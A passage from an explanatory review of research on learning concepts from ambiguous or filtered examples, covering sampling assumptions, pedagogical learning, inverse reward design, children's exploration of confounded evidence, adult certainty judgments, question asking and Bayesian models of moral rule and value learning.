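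In a further experiment with another 298 people, Hendrickson and colleagues told some participants that the twelve examples came from a random draw, and others that a helpful teacher had picked the extra eight. Participants told about the random draw widened the category. Those told about the teacher answered much like people who had seen only four examples, although strong sampling predicts a narrower category. The researchers concede that a Bayesian model can fit both kinds of task only if it switches to weak sampling when there are two categories, and that the theory does not explain why people should switch.

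### Do people allow for missing cases?

*Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that people can discount a filtered sample. In its first experiment, 100 students played scientists on an unexplored island and saw 20 small birds, all with "plaxium blood". Half were told that, for lack of time, the expedition had caught only small birds and then tested them (*category sampling*). The other half were told that it had collected only animals that tested positive for plaxium (*property sampling*).

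If the expedition collected whatever had plaxium (property sampling), the lack of eagles and frogs suggests that those animals don't have it. If it caught only small birds (category sampling), the lack of eagles is no evidence of whether they have it. The students took this difference into account and extended plaxium to fewer kinds of animal under property sampling. When the researchers added five other animals without plaxium, generalization fell sharply in the category group but showed no clear change in the property group, who had already inferred from the absence of such animals that they lacked plaxium.

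A second experiment, run online with 225 people, varied the sample size. Participants learned about rocks on a distant planet, where a robot had either a claw that could pick up only small rocks or a camera that detected a substance called plaxium. After two small rocks, the groups did not clearly differ. After six and after twelve, the camera group was much more doubtful than the claw group that large rocks contained plaxium.

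People were less reliable at taking into account how common each size of rock was. If large rocks are rare, their absence from the camera's sample means less, so the camera and claw groups should differ less. In a third experiment with 789 people, the researchers told about half of them that small rocks outnumbered large ones by about six to one, and told the rest the reverse. The difference between the camera and claw groups did not clearly shrink when large rocks were rare. It did shrink for the largest rocks in a fourth experiment with 423 people, in which the ratio was about 25 to 1 and an extra screen of pictures emphasized it.

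This may also explain why the hint about the fruit failed. Hayes and colleagues explained the claw and the camera explicitly and, in the rock experiments, required people to pass a comprehension test before continuing. Navarro and colleagues thought their own hint had been too subtle. It seems that people can allow for how a sample was selected, but often do so only when the selection is obvious. Even then, the selection doesn't affect every judgment. In *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set*, Bosch found that people generalized a property less when the contrasting examples were more diverse, whether the sampling was weak or strong.

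Hayes and colleagues' model adds a filter *S*, which is 1 for cases that could have entered the sample and 0 for the rest. Under each hypothesis, the model then spreads probability only over the cases that pass. If the person in the four-scene example could show only figures with minds in still air, only two good scenes could have appeared under each of the three hypotheses. The posterior returns to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, even if the person picked at random from the available good scenes.

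However, the learner has to know the whole filter. Suppose it knows that every figure had to have a mind, but wrongly believes that the weather could vary. The hypotheses then have 4, 4 and 2 eligible scenes. The posterior becomes 0.35, 0.35 and 0.31, so correcting only for the missing puppets has tripled the probability that wind matters.

### Learning from a teacher

A learner can draw stronger conclusions from a person who chooses examples in order to teach. The equation for the teacher depends on what the learner will infer, and the learner's inference in turn depends on how the teacher chooses:

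*p*_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*_teacher(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*).

Shafto and colleagues solve the two equations together. They start from a teacher who chooses examples at random, work out what a learner would infer, let the teacher choose again with that learner in mind, and repeat until nothing changes.

They tested the solution with a "rectangle game". A teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it, and a learner guesses the rectangle from those points. With two points inside, the model predicts that the teacher will choose opposite corners and that the learner will draw the tightest rectangle around them. It also predicts that the teacher will place outside points just beyond the edge.

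Seventy-three students took part, 18 of whom taught before they learned. After adjusting for area, 87% of the teachers' inside points were in the corners, and 97% of their outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not.

Surprisingly, the same reasoning does not help the learner choose between "looks happy" and "looks happy and has a mind" in the four scenes. If the learner believes that a helpful teacher chose each of the two good scenes separately, with α = 1, then after one round of the calculation the posterior is 0.48 for each of these concepts and 0.03 for "looks happy and no wind". A teacher would have had equal reason to show a smiling puppet whichever of the first two concepts they meant, so the missing puppet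 does not favor either. But a teacher who meant the unusual wind concept would have had more reason to show a windy scene, since a learner would hardly guess that concept without help.

This looks close to common sense, since people also worry about minds and ignore wind. But it assumes the teacher knew which hypotheses the learner was considering. A teacher who never thought of wind would also have left it out of the examples, whether or not it mattered to them.

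Real teaching also has more structure than this simple calculation allows. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught regular expressions (patterns that match some strings of text and not others) by giving example strings. It found that the helpful examples came in clusters, so they were not independent and their order carried information. A learning program could use those clusters to learn faster.

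Assuming that demonstrations were chosen to teach can make a robot worse at inferring a person's goal, even when the person is trying to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compared a "literal" robot, which assumes that the person is simply pursuing the goal, with a "pedagogic" robot, which assumes that the person is trying to teach it. In theory, the pedagogic robot does best with a person who teaches exactly as it assumes and worst with a person who is not teaching at all. With real people who were trying to teach, it did worse than the literal robot because they did not teach quite as it assumed.

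### A stated reward as evidence

Designers sometimes write a *reward function*, a formula that scores outcomes, instead of giving examples. This can leave the same gaps, because designers test the formula only on the situations they think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer wrote it for.

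In an example used to explain inverse reward design (IRD), an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward leaves out lava. A robot that follows this reward literally may take the shortest route to the target, straight through lava. A robot using IRD reasons that a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behavior in the places Alice considered, so she may have meant either reward.

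To formalize this, the researchers describe a route by its *features*, such as the number of steps on grass, and score it by a weighted sum of them. Let *w* be the weights Alice truly wants, *v* the weights she wrote, and *M* the environment she had in mind. Let φ(*v*, *M*) be the average features of the routes that a robot following *v* would take in *M*. Alice is likely to write rewards that work well there:

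*p*(*v* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β *w* · φ(*v*, *M*)),

where β measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives

*p*(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ *p*(*w*) exp(β *w* · φ(*v*, *M*)) / *Z*(*w*).

Here *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. If *M* contains no lava, every route in it has zero steps on lava, so the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and *Z*(*w*). If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about lava doesn't change, just as under weak sampling.

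The robot still has to act on that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of possible weights from the posterior and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. Maximizing expected reward would ignore the uncertainty, because it gives the same plan as using the average weights. Comparing worst cases requires a reference point, since a reward of zero is arbitrary. In their preliminary tests, the average features of routes in the training environment worked best as that reference, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones.

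"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method, IRD, on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while 5% of each test map was lava. Robots using IRD entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors always agreed in training but disagreed about some new cells. The designer's reward relied on only one sensor, but the robot could not tell which one she cared about, so it went to a target that both recognized.

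A harder version had no lava feature. Each type of terrain produced 50 raw measurements, and the designer fitted a reward to samples of grass, dirt and target. IRD still avoided lava almost as well, but it did considerably worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that sorted terrain into the three known types. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behavior planned from the classifier's output, and work out how uncertain to be about that sum. Finding this sum is harder in this case because the classifier's output is not a linear function of the measurements.

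The method has several limits. Worst-case planning avoids everything unfamiliar, so the robot would also stay away from an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. The prior must also include a reward function close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as color values, a weighted sum of them might not be able to express what Alice wants. The method's model of her mistakes is also simple and does not cover a designer who repeatedly errs in the same direction.

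IRD also needs information that labeled data often lack. In the setup of *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot already knows the written reward, the rewards the designer could have chosen from, and how a robot would behave under each of them in the training environment. Some models, such as the one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), leave out the designer's situation by treating the written reward as independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. This removes the evidence IRD relies on.

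Pedagogical learning and IRD can therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same omission. Alice's leaving out lava is informative if she considered it and decided it needed no penalty, but not if it never occurred to her. The written reward is the same in both cases, so the robot needs some other record of what she considered. A designer can supply one for a small set of test maps, but it is much harder to reconstruct what each person considered in a large collection of cases labeled by many people.

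## Do people notice when the evidence is ambiguous?

In the tank story, a person looking through the photographs might have asked whether the network was meant to find tanks or sunshine. If people reliably notice this kind of ambiguity, designers could study how they do it and build the same ability into a machine. Psychologists have tested children and adults on similar problems, and the results depend on which of three responses counts as noticing, since people can show some without the others. Someone may *behave* as if uncertain, for example by taking more photographs. They may *know* that they are uncertain and admit they can't yet tell what the label means. Or they may *name the rival concepts* by pointing out that every picture of a tank also shows sunshine.

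### A toy with two levers

Evidence is *confounded* when two possible causes always occur together, so nobody can tell which one produced the effect. Schulz and Bonawitz, in *Serious fun* (2007), tested how 64 preschoolers with a mean age of 57 months respond to such evidence. Each child saw a red box with two levers, which made a toy duck and a straw puppet pop up in the middle. The children could not tell by looking at the box which lever moved which toy.

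In the confounded condition, the child and the experimenter each pressed one lever, always at the same time. Children in three control groups also saw each lever work alone, so they could learn that one raised the duck and the other the puppet. The experimenter then put a new yellow box beside the red one and left the child to play for a minute. Children normally prefer a new toy.

The table shows how many children preferred the red box. The counts in its second and third columns follow from the test statistics in the paper.

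| What the child saw | Played longer with the red box | Reached for the red box first | Worked each lever separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three joint presses (confounded) | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Two joint presses, then each lever alone | 3 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| One joint press, then each lever alone | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Each lever alone, with a joint press before and after | 5 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 7 of 14 |

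The children seem to have been attracted by the ambiguity itself. All four groups had seen the duck and puppet for about the same length of time. The control groups that saw two joint presses were no keener on the red box than the group that saw one, which suggests that the children weren't simply enjoying seeing two toys pop up at once.

The last column is weaker evidence that the children were running experiments. Twelve children in the confounded group worked the levers separately, which would have shown them how the box worked. But 20 of the 46 control children did the same, although they had already seen how it worked and spent less time with it. Schulz and Bonawitz did not test what the children learned from their play. They also note that most of the children were visitors to a science museum.

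The levers resemble the tanks and the sunshine, which always appeared together. The missing puppets in the four-scene example are a harder problem because having a mind never varied. A child would face the same kind of problem in wondering whether the box works only in this room, or only while an adult is present. The experiment did not test whether children consider these possibilities.

### Judging how much evidence is enough

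Children also adjust how long they explore. In *Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses*, Siegel, Magid and colleagues (2021) had children guess what was in a box from the sound it made when shaken. In one experiment, children were told that one box held either a shiny pencil or a plain one, and that another held either a shiny pencil or a small pillow. Both boxes actually held shiny pencils and sounded the same. Asked which box to open to find the shiny pencil, 13 of 16 children chose the one that might have held a pillow. To prefer that box, they had to consider the sound a pillow would have made, which they had not heard.

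In four further experiments, 96 children aged four to eight saw two tubes holding different numbers of marbles. The experimenter secretly emptied one tube into the box, and the child could shake it for as long as they liked before guessing which. Siegel and colleagues assumed that people hear number on a logarithmic scale, so that the ease of telling *l* marbles from *m* marbles is

*d*′ = |log *l* − log *m*| / σ,

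where σ is the amount of noise in the child's hearing. By this formula, 8 marbles are almost five times as easy to tell from 2 as from 6. Across 16 pairs of numbers, average shaking time rose as *d*′ fell, with a correlation of 0.95. The number of marbles actually in the box had no clear effect.

A Bayesian learner makes a similar comparison when it weighs rival hypotheses. But these children did not have to think of the rival hypothesis themselves, because the experimenter had told them what else might be in the box. Shaking the box longer also would not help if both hypotheses predicted the same sound, which is closer to the learner's position in the four-scene example.

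### Exploring before being able to say why

*Exploration Decisions Precede and Improve Explicit Uncertainty Judgments in Preschoolers* (Lapidow, Killeen and Walker, 2020) compared what children explore with what they report. Four- and five-year-olds saw three paper windows: a clear one, one with a bar across it and a fully covered one. Each might have a particular shape behind it, such as a heart. When 45 children could look behind just one window, 64% chose the covered one, and the rate was about the same at both ages.

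Another 43 children rated how sure they were that each window contained the heart, from 1 (not sure) to 3 (very sure). At first, the four-year-olds' average ratings were 2.5 for the clear window, 2.7 for the barred one and 2.4 for the covered one, with no reliable difference between them. The five-year-olds were surer about the clear window (2.9) than about the barred (2.4) or covered one (2.3). The four-year-olds therefore chose the most informative window before their ratings showed any sign that they knew they were uncertain about it.

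The barred window is the closest match to an underdetermined concept. Everything in view fits a heart, but the bar hides the part that could show the shape isn't one. In one of the first two rounds, the experimenter used a heart or other shape with a piece missing exactly where the bar would cover it, then revealed the whole shape. Afterward, the four-year-olds' ratings fell to 2.2 for the barred window and 1.9 for the covered one. The surprise seems to have made them more cautious. A system whose training data contain no surprising cases would not get this correction.

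Preschoolers may also consider how valuable the information is. Lapidow and Bonawitz (2023), in *What's in the box?*, report that the children consider ambiguity, expected value and the chance to inform a later decision.

Köksal, Sodian and Legare (2021), in *Young children's metacognitive awareness of confounded evidence*, asked 60 five- and six-year-olds whether they knew enough to classify an object. The children first learned that certain cubes, called "tomas", make a box light up, even when an ineffective cube is on the box too. The experimenter then put two new cubes on the box together, and it lit up. The experimenter asked each child whether they knew if the green cube was a toma, or whether they needed to know more.

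With the cubes together, 32 children (53%) indicated that they did not know enough. The other 28 claimed to know, although the experimenter gave them a chance to admit that they were guessing. In a comparison condition, where the cube had just lit the box by itself, only 3 children indicated that they did not know enough.

The children found it harder to explain the problem. Over three confounded trials, 24 children (40%) gave the right reason at least once, for instance that they couldn't tell which cube made the box light up. But of the 30 children who said they did not know and were then asked how to find out, 23 suggested putting the cube on the box alone, which would settle the question.

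### What makes adults feel certain?

In *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning*, Martí, Mollica and colleagues (2018) asked 552 adults to work out the meaning of a made-up word, "daxxy". Objects varied in color, size and shape, and a hidden rule such as "red" or "red and small" determined which were daxxy. On each of 24 trials, people guessed whether an object was daxxy, learned the answer and reported whether they were certain what the word meant.

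The researchers compared these reports with an ideal Bayesian learner that saw the same examples. The model's accuracy predicted people's accuracy fairly well (R² = 0.50). Once the analysis allowed for differences between people and between rules, the best predictor of how certain people felt was how many of their last five answers had been correct, rather than the model's uncertainty. Recent accuracy alone accounted for 58% of the variation in average certainty. Marti told ZME Science that people could get the first 19 guesses wrong and still feel very confident if they got the last five right.

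The evidence had some influence on how certain people felt. Martí and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty about the possible rules and about which objects were daxxy. Uncertainty about the objects matched people's average certainty at least as well as recent accuracy did, though it fell behind in the fuller analysis. When the researchers combined the leading predictors, uncertainty about the objects contributed about half as much as recent accuracy, and uncertainty about the rules made no clear contribution. People seem to have had some sense of which cases were doubtful, but little sense of how many rules were still possible.

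People also became certain while several rules still fit everything they had seen. For example, "red" and "not green" fit equally well when every object is red or green. Recent success is therefore a poor guide to whether the examples underdetermine the concept. Someone who takes "good scene" to mean "looks happy" will be right about every new scene that has a mind and still air. They would become more certain with each correct answer while learning nothing about puppets.

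Martí and colleagues ran a second experiment without feedback, in which 577 people saw all eight labeled objects at once. Accuracy on a later test was again the best predictor of certainty. But people reported their certainty before taking the test, so they could not have based it on their scores. The result may only mean that people who understood the rule knew that they did. In a third experiment, 536 people reported whether they were certain about each answer. Recent accuracy explained 70% of the variation in average certainty, and the model's uncertainty about the objects explained 61%.

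Mills, Chen and colleagues (2023) also removed feedback in *Towards a model of confidence judgments in concept learning*. Several leading theories of confidence failed to predict people's reports, and the measures that predicted them best took account of each person's own pattern of answers. The habit of judging certainty by results may develop with age. Yang, Marti and colleagues (2024) gave children a similar task in *Emergence of certainty representations for guiding concept learning*. They found that an ideal learning model could explain younger children's certainty, while older children's certainty mainly followed how well they had been doing.

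One explanation from Martí and colleagues is that people keep a single hypothesis in mind, drawn from the posterior, and have no access to the rest. This would change how to interpret the number game results. If 100 people each settled on one hypothesis, with more of them choosing the more probable ones, their average answers could look like those of a learner that averages over every hypothesis, even though no individual was in doubt. A designer who copied one such person would lose the uncertainty that makes the group's answers useful. This explanation is still a conjecture. Markant, Settles and Gureckis (2015) describe a continuum from learners whose choice of evidence depends on one hypothesis to learners who combine information from many.

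### Different concepts under the same word

Three of the same researchers later studied whether people know how much their concepts differ from other people's. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half American politicians. When a question was repeated, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

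The researchers then used a statistical method to group people who answered alike. In samples of up to 100 people, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 versions of each concept of a politician. The chance that two people picked at random shared a version was 14% to 70% for animals, depending on the word, and 13% to 33% for politicians.

After each answer, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They typically guessed about two-thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. The guesses rose only for answers that more than about 80% of people shared.

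The study asked for judgments of similarity, so it does not show how often people would label cases differently. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin may still call exactly the same birds finches. But the study does suggest a problem with relying on labelers to point out gaps, because someone who assumes that everyone shares their concept of harm has little reason to explain which version they are using.

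People can treat open disagreement as a sign that the evidence is ambiguous. Amemiya, Heyman and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Children use disagreement to infer what happened*, told children aged 7 to 11 about two adults who had overheard a remark and were both sure what the speaker wanted. When the adults disagreed, children were more likely to infer that the remark had been an ambiguous one, such as "My wagon would look better in a new color", and older children made this inference more strongly. This sign is missing when labelers agree on every training case.

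### Do people ask the best questions?

A learner that knows it is uncertain still has to think of a useful question. In *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) tested whether people can do this, using a version of the game Battleship in which three ships are hidden on a six-by-six grid, with about 1.6 million possible boards. For any question, the researchers could calculate the expected information gain, which is how much the answer would reduce uncertainty on average.

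Forty people looked at 18 partly uncovered boards and typed one question about each. They could ask anything that had a short answer, such as a number or a single location. Of the 605 questions the researchers could score, only 19 asked for something the board already showed. But on all 18 boards, most questions were much less informative than the best ones. The most common question, asked 185 times, was how many tiles long a certain ship was. Only 47 questions asked for the location of part of a ship, which can be especially informative.

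In two follow-up experiments, people judged questions that others had written and strongly preferred the best ones, so they could evidently recognize a good question more easily than they could think of one. Motivation may explain some of the difference, because the first experiment paid people for each valid question, good or not. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) proposes that people come up with questions by searching for informative ones with limited mental resources. According to *Why is Toma late to school again?*, preschoolers can also judge how effective different questions would be, given the hypotheses under consideration.

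People sometimes keep asking questions after they have enough evidence to know the answer. In *Sources of Developmental Change in the Efficiency of Information Search* (2016), Ruggeri, Lombrozo and colleagues had 7-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults find out which category of objects had a new property, such as living on a distant planet. There were 14 possible answers, including animals, birds and owls. Participants did better than random search but worse than the best strategy, and children were more likely than adults to continue after only one possibility remained. Testoni (2023), in *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task*, found that adults also ask pointless questions at particular stages of a guessing game with tens of thousands of recorded dialogues.

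Such questions are worthless only if the right answer is among the 14 possibilities. Designers can't list every candidate value concept, so one more check may be worthwhile.

### Which of these abilities would a machine need?

A child can learn how the lever box works without realizing that there was anything to learn, because playing with it is safe and reveals the answer. A system learning a value concept should not build smiling puppets to see what happens, and building them would not show whether they were good anyway. Only a person can judge that, so it is not enough for the system to behave as if it were uncertain.

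To defer, the system has to detect that it is uncertain about a case, but it does not have to identify why. Asking a useful question requires more, because the system has to represent at least two rival concepts and find a case on which they disagree. It could describe that case, such as a smiling puppet, without putting the concepts into words.

There is good evidence that people, even four-year-olds, act as if they are uncertain when the evidence is ambiguous. Whether they know they are uncertain is less clear, because almost half the children in Köksal and colleagues' study claimed knowledge they did not have, and adults' certainty depended heavily on recent success. The evidence that people can name the competing possibilities comes from tasks where those possibilities were easy to find. The children could see both levers or both cubes, and the Battleship players knew the rules that defined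 every possible board. A person labeling scenes has no such list of possibilities, and these experiments do not show that they would notice that every figure in the scenes has a mind.

Most people would probably agree that the missing puppet matters once someone mentions it. Soares worried that the designers would never think to mention it. Similarly, the Battleship players seldom thought of the best questions but recognized them when they saw them. This suggests that the machine should propose cases and people should judge which ones matter. More than one person should judge each important case, because people overestimate how many others share their concepts.

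## Do value concepts differ from other concepts?

In the number game, the computer program determines whether a number such as 32 fits the concept. Nothing similar determines whether failing to help someone counts as "harm", so models of how people learn about numbers and dogs may not describe how they learn what to value. Researchers have applied the same Bayesian tools to moral rules and to concern for other people. The tools carry over reasonably well, but with values, unlike in the number game, a person may have no settled verdict on a new case, and labels from many people may mix several concepts.

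### Does a rule against harm also forbid allowing it?

Children learn not to break promises, but few conclude that they must also stop everyone else from breaking theirs. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that the size principle can explain why children learn rules of this narrower kind. A rule against producing a bad outcome covers fewer cases than a rule against producing or allowing it. If a child hears only about people who produced bad outcomes, both rules fit the examples, and the size principle favors the narrower one.

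*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the study, describes how people judged new cases after seeing examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule. When the examples were acts that caused an outcome, people extended the rule to similar acts but not to failures to prevent the outcome. They applied the rule to failures to act only if the examples included them.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) found that after a single example of a violation, people inferred that the rule forbade only acts. The size principle alone could hardly explain this, because one example favors the narrower rule by only 2 to 1 if the wider rule covers twice as many cases. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people also rely on an overhypothesis, like the one about the bags of marbles. Most rules they have learned forbid acts, so they expect the next one to do the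 same.

To test this, the researchers varied the rules people learned before interpreting a new one. People were more likely to think the new rule forbade allowing an outcome if they had learned three rules against allowing outcomes than if they had learned three against producing them. Three such rules had more effect than a single rule. In another study, examples of laws that punish accidents made people more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

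A system that learned "harm" in this way from examples of violent acts would conclude that letting someone drown is not harm, which could easily be wrong. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, points out that people often wrong each other by omission, for instance through unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Parents mostly tell children what to do and what not to do, so a child's narrow reading can be reasonable given what the parents say and still miss part of what they believe.

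People also have defaults for cases that no rule covers. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) found that people who learned prohibitions assumed that everything else was allowed, while people who learned permissions assumed that everything else was forbidden. Those who learned one of each still tended to assume that the rest was allowed, but less so if an action could be harmful, so they seem to have considered the stakes as well as the examples.

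*Learning social rules* objects that moral rules, unlike arbitrary ones, have purposes. Someone who asks what a rule is for may decide that it should cover more or fewer cases. For instance, if only men may vote, it is hard to think of a purpose for voting rights that applies to men but not to women. A player in the number game has no reason to correct "powers of two" in this way, because the program's rule has no purpose.

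### Whom does a rule cover?

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, quantitatively tested the size principle in moral learning. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, usually divided between "Hibbles" and "Glerks". About a third of each group wore ribbons. The adults then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers from one group were each described as breaking a rule. The rule could apply to that group alone or to everyone on the island.

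If the group makes up a share β of the islanders, four violations favor the narrow rule by a factor of (1/β)^4. With equal priors, the probability that the rule covers everyone is therefore β^4/(1 + β^4). The table compares this probability with how often adults said that a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking the rule. It also shows their average confidence, from 1 to 7, that they knew the rule.

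| Share of islanders in the group with the violations | Predicted chance that the rule covers everyone | Adults who applied it to the other group | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 4.8 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 4.7 |

The adults responded to group size in the predicted direction, but much more weakly than predicted. Between the top and bottom rows, the predicted odds of an inclusive rule rise by a factor of 256, while the odds in people's answers rose by a factor of about 2.4.

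Partington and colleagues attribute the difference to a prior in favor of inclusive rules. But a single prior does not fit all three rows, because it would have to favor inclusive rules by about 240 to 1 to explain the first and only about 2 to 1 to explain the last. People may have brought very different priors to the task, or they may have given the size of the group less weight than the principle requires.

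People's confidence also differed from the model's, which is close to certainty when the violations come from a 20% minority. People were no surer of the rule in that condition than in the other two. Among 120 children, those aged seven and eight responded to group size much as adults did. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, whichever group had broken it.

### How much do other people count?

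Other value questions concern trade-offs, such as whether to help a cousin a little or a stranger more. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, modeled how a child could learn such trade-offs by watching other people choose. In their model, the value that person *i* places on the welfare of person *j* is

α_*ij* = φ_*ij* + Σ *w*_*p* *f*_*p*(*i*, *j*),

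where the sum runs over kinds of relationship *p*. The function *f*_*p* equals 1 if the relationship holds between the two people and 0 otherwise, and *w*_*p* is the weight that person *i* gives it. The relationships are being kin, belonging to the same group, having cooperated directly, belonging to a wider cooperative community, and simply being another person. A separate weight covers the person's own interests, and φ_*ij* stands for personal feelings such as love or hatred.

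In this model, people usually choose the option they value more but sometimes make mistakes, with the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × its expected value). The learner infers people's weights from their choices using Bayes' rule, without the size principle. It also assumes that members of a group have similar weights and estimates the group's average, so it learns something about each person from the others' choices.

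Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran simulations with 20 artificial people in two groups. The learner saw between 500 and 2,000 choices, mostly made by its relatives and other members of its own group. It quickly inferred those people's weights but remained uncertain about the other group's. A system that must detect where its data are sparse would need this kind of uncertainty. The simulations show that this kind of learning is possible, but not that children learn this way.

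Even with the correct model, a learner may be unable to determine a person's values from her choices. Suppose a woman repeatedly gives a benefit of 10 to one of her cousins instead of a benefit of 14 to a stranger, and all her cousins belong to her own ethnic group. If she makes no mistakes, 10(*w*_kin + *w*_group + *w*_all) must exceed 14*w*_all, so *w*_kin + *w*_group must be more than 0.4*w*_all. The learner could estimate this sum more precisely from more choices about cousins, but it could not separate her loyalty to family from her loyalty to the ethnic group. To do that, it would have to see how she treats unrelated members of the group.

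Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity. Someone who cooperates with a few people from another group may be impartial, or may be biased but have a few friends in that group. The person may not know which is true.

### Would a machine that learns like a person learn the same values?

Sotala replied to Soares that a machine that forms concepts as people do might learn similar value concepts. *My new paper* distinguishes defining a concept, which means giving necessary and sufficient criteria for it, from specifying it, which can mean building a system able to learn it. Designers who can't define well-being might still be able to specify it. In *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, Kumar (2016) describes a later project intended to apply deep learning to "moral concepts", the concepts through which people define their moral values.

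Sotala listed four complications: human thought depends on having a body, the brain may contain leftovers from earlier stages of evolution, concepts are social, and designers need some way to check whether a machine's concepts match people's. The first seems to affect "harm" especially, since people learn part of what harm means by being hurt.

Another hope is that the same data will lead any good learner to the same concepts, however it works. In the discussion of a later *Concept Safety* post, Sotala (2015) said this assumes that the best way to organize the data is the same for brain cells and digital computers, and that the brain has evolved something close to it. Sotala thought the first assumption was probably not literally true. He thought the second might hold for combining sight and touch, which people do almost optimally, but was less likely to hold for recent activities such as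 abstract mathematics.

In experiments by Ayars and Nichols, people with the same learning mechanisms interpreted a new rule differently after learning different earlier rules. To interpret new rules as people do, a machine would therefore need a similar history of examples as well as a similar way of learning.

### The same behavior can express different values

The person who supplies the evidence also has concepts, and the learner may misread them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman looking for coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she assumes the building is locked, she will go to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast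 food.

Rane and colleagues call her simplified picture of the situation a *construal*. Standard methods infer her rewards, *R*, from her path, ζ, on the assumption that she plans with a correct picture of how the world works. Their method infers the rewards and the construal, *T̃*, together:

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) *P*(*R*, *T̃*).

Suppose the observer initially considers her equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know the way through. Her trip to the fast-food restaurant rules out only one of the four combinations, that she prefers the bakery and knows the way. The probability that she prefers fast food therefore rises to two-thirds, not to certainty. If she later chooses the bakery when both places are in plain view, the observer can conclude that she prefers it and had not known the way through the unlocked building.

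The cost of ignoring construals can be large. Rane and colleagues show that the resulting difference in performance has an upper limit of

γ|*R*|_max/(1 − γ)² × *d*,

where |*R*|_max is the size of the largest reward, *d* measures the largest mismatch between the person's picture and reality, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much future rewards count. When γ is 0.9, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90. When it is 0.99, the factor is 9,900.

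To test the method, the researchers replaced the city with mazes that contained a pink goal and a yellow goal. Notches in the walls worked as shortcuts, but some of the simulated walkers did not notice them. In the hardest case, a walker preferred pink but did not notice the notches. It could reach pink without them in only one of three mazes, so it went to yellow in the other two. A model that inferred only rewards gave high confidence to the wrong answer, that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

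A hundred people then watched the same four walkers and judged which goal each preferred. In the hardest case, 70% were right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and 0.76 with the rewards-only model, but these correlations are weak evidence because each rests on only four cases. The instructions had also warned participants that walkers might not notice the notches. So people could use the alternative construal once they knew about it, but the experiment did not test whether they would have thought of it themselves.

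Labels can mislead a learner in the same way. A labeler who mistakes a lifelike robot for a person may call a scene good, and the label will then seem to show that having a mind doesn't matter.

### From known values to new ones

People often solve the value generalization problem when they predict what others want. De Font-Reaulx observes that we can predict a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because we assume the stranger values health. If people value many things as means to other things, a learner can infer new values from values it already knows.

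De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome *o* is

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ *Impact*(*o*, *x*_*i*),

where *r*(*o*) is the value of *o* for its own sake. *Impact* is the difference that *o* makes, in the person's view, to the expected value of each further outcome *x*_*i*. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. If she thinks that a vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. A learner that knew only that she liked being vaccinated would be lost if a pill replaced the injection.

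This structure could also help with the smiling puppet. A simple version of *Impact* compares the probability of happiness with and without a smile, so it assigns value to a smile because smiling people are more often happy. De Font-Reaulx recommends instead calculating what would happen if someone *made* the outcome occur. Making a puppet smile does not make anyone happy, so the puppet's smile has no value for a person who values happiness.

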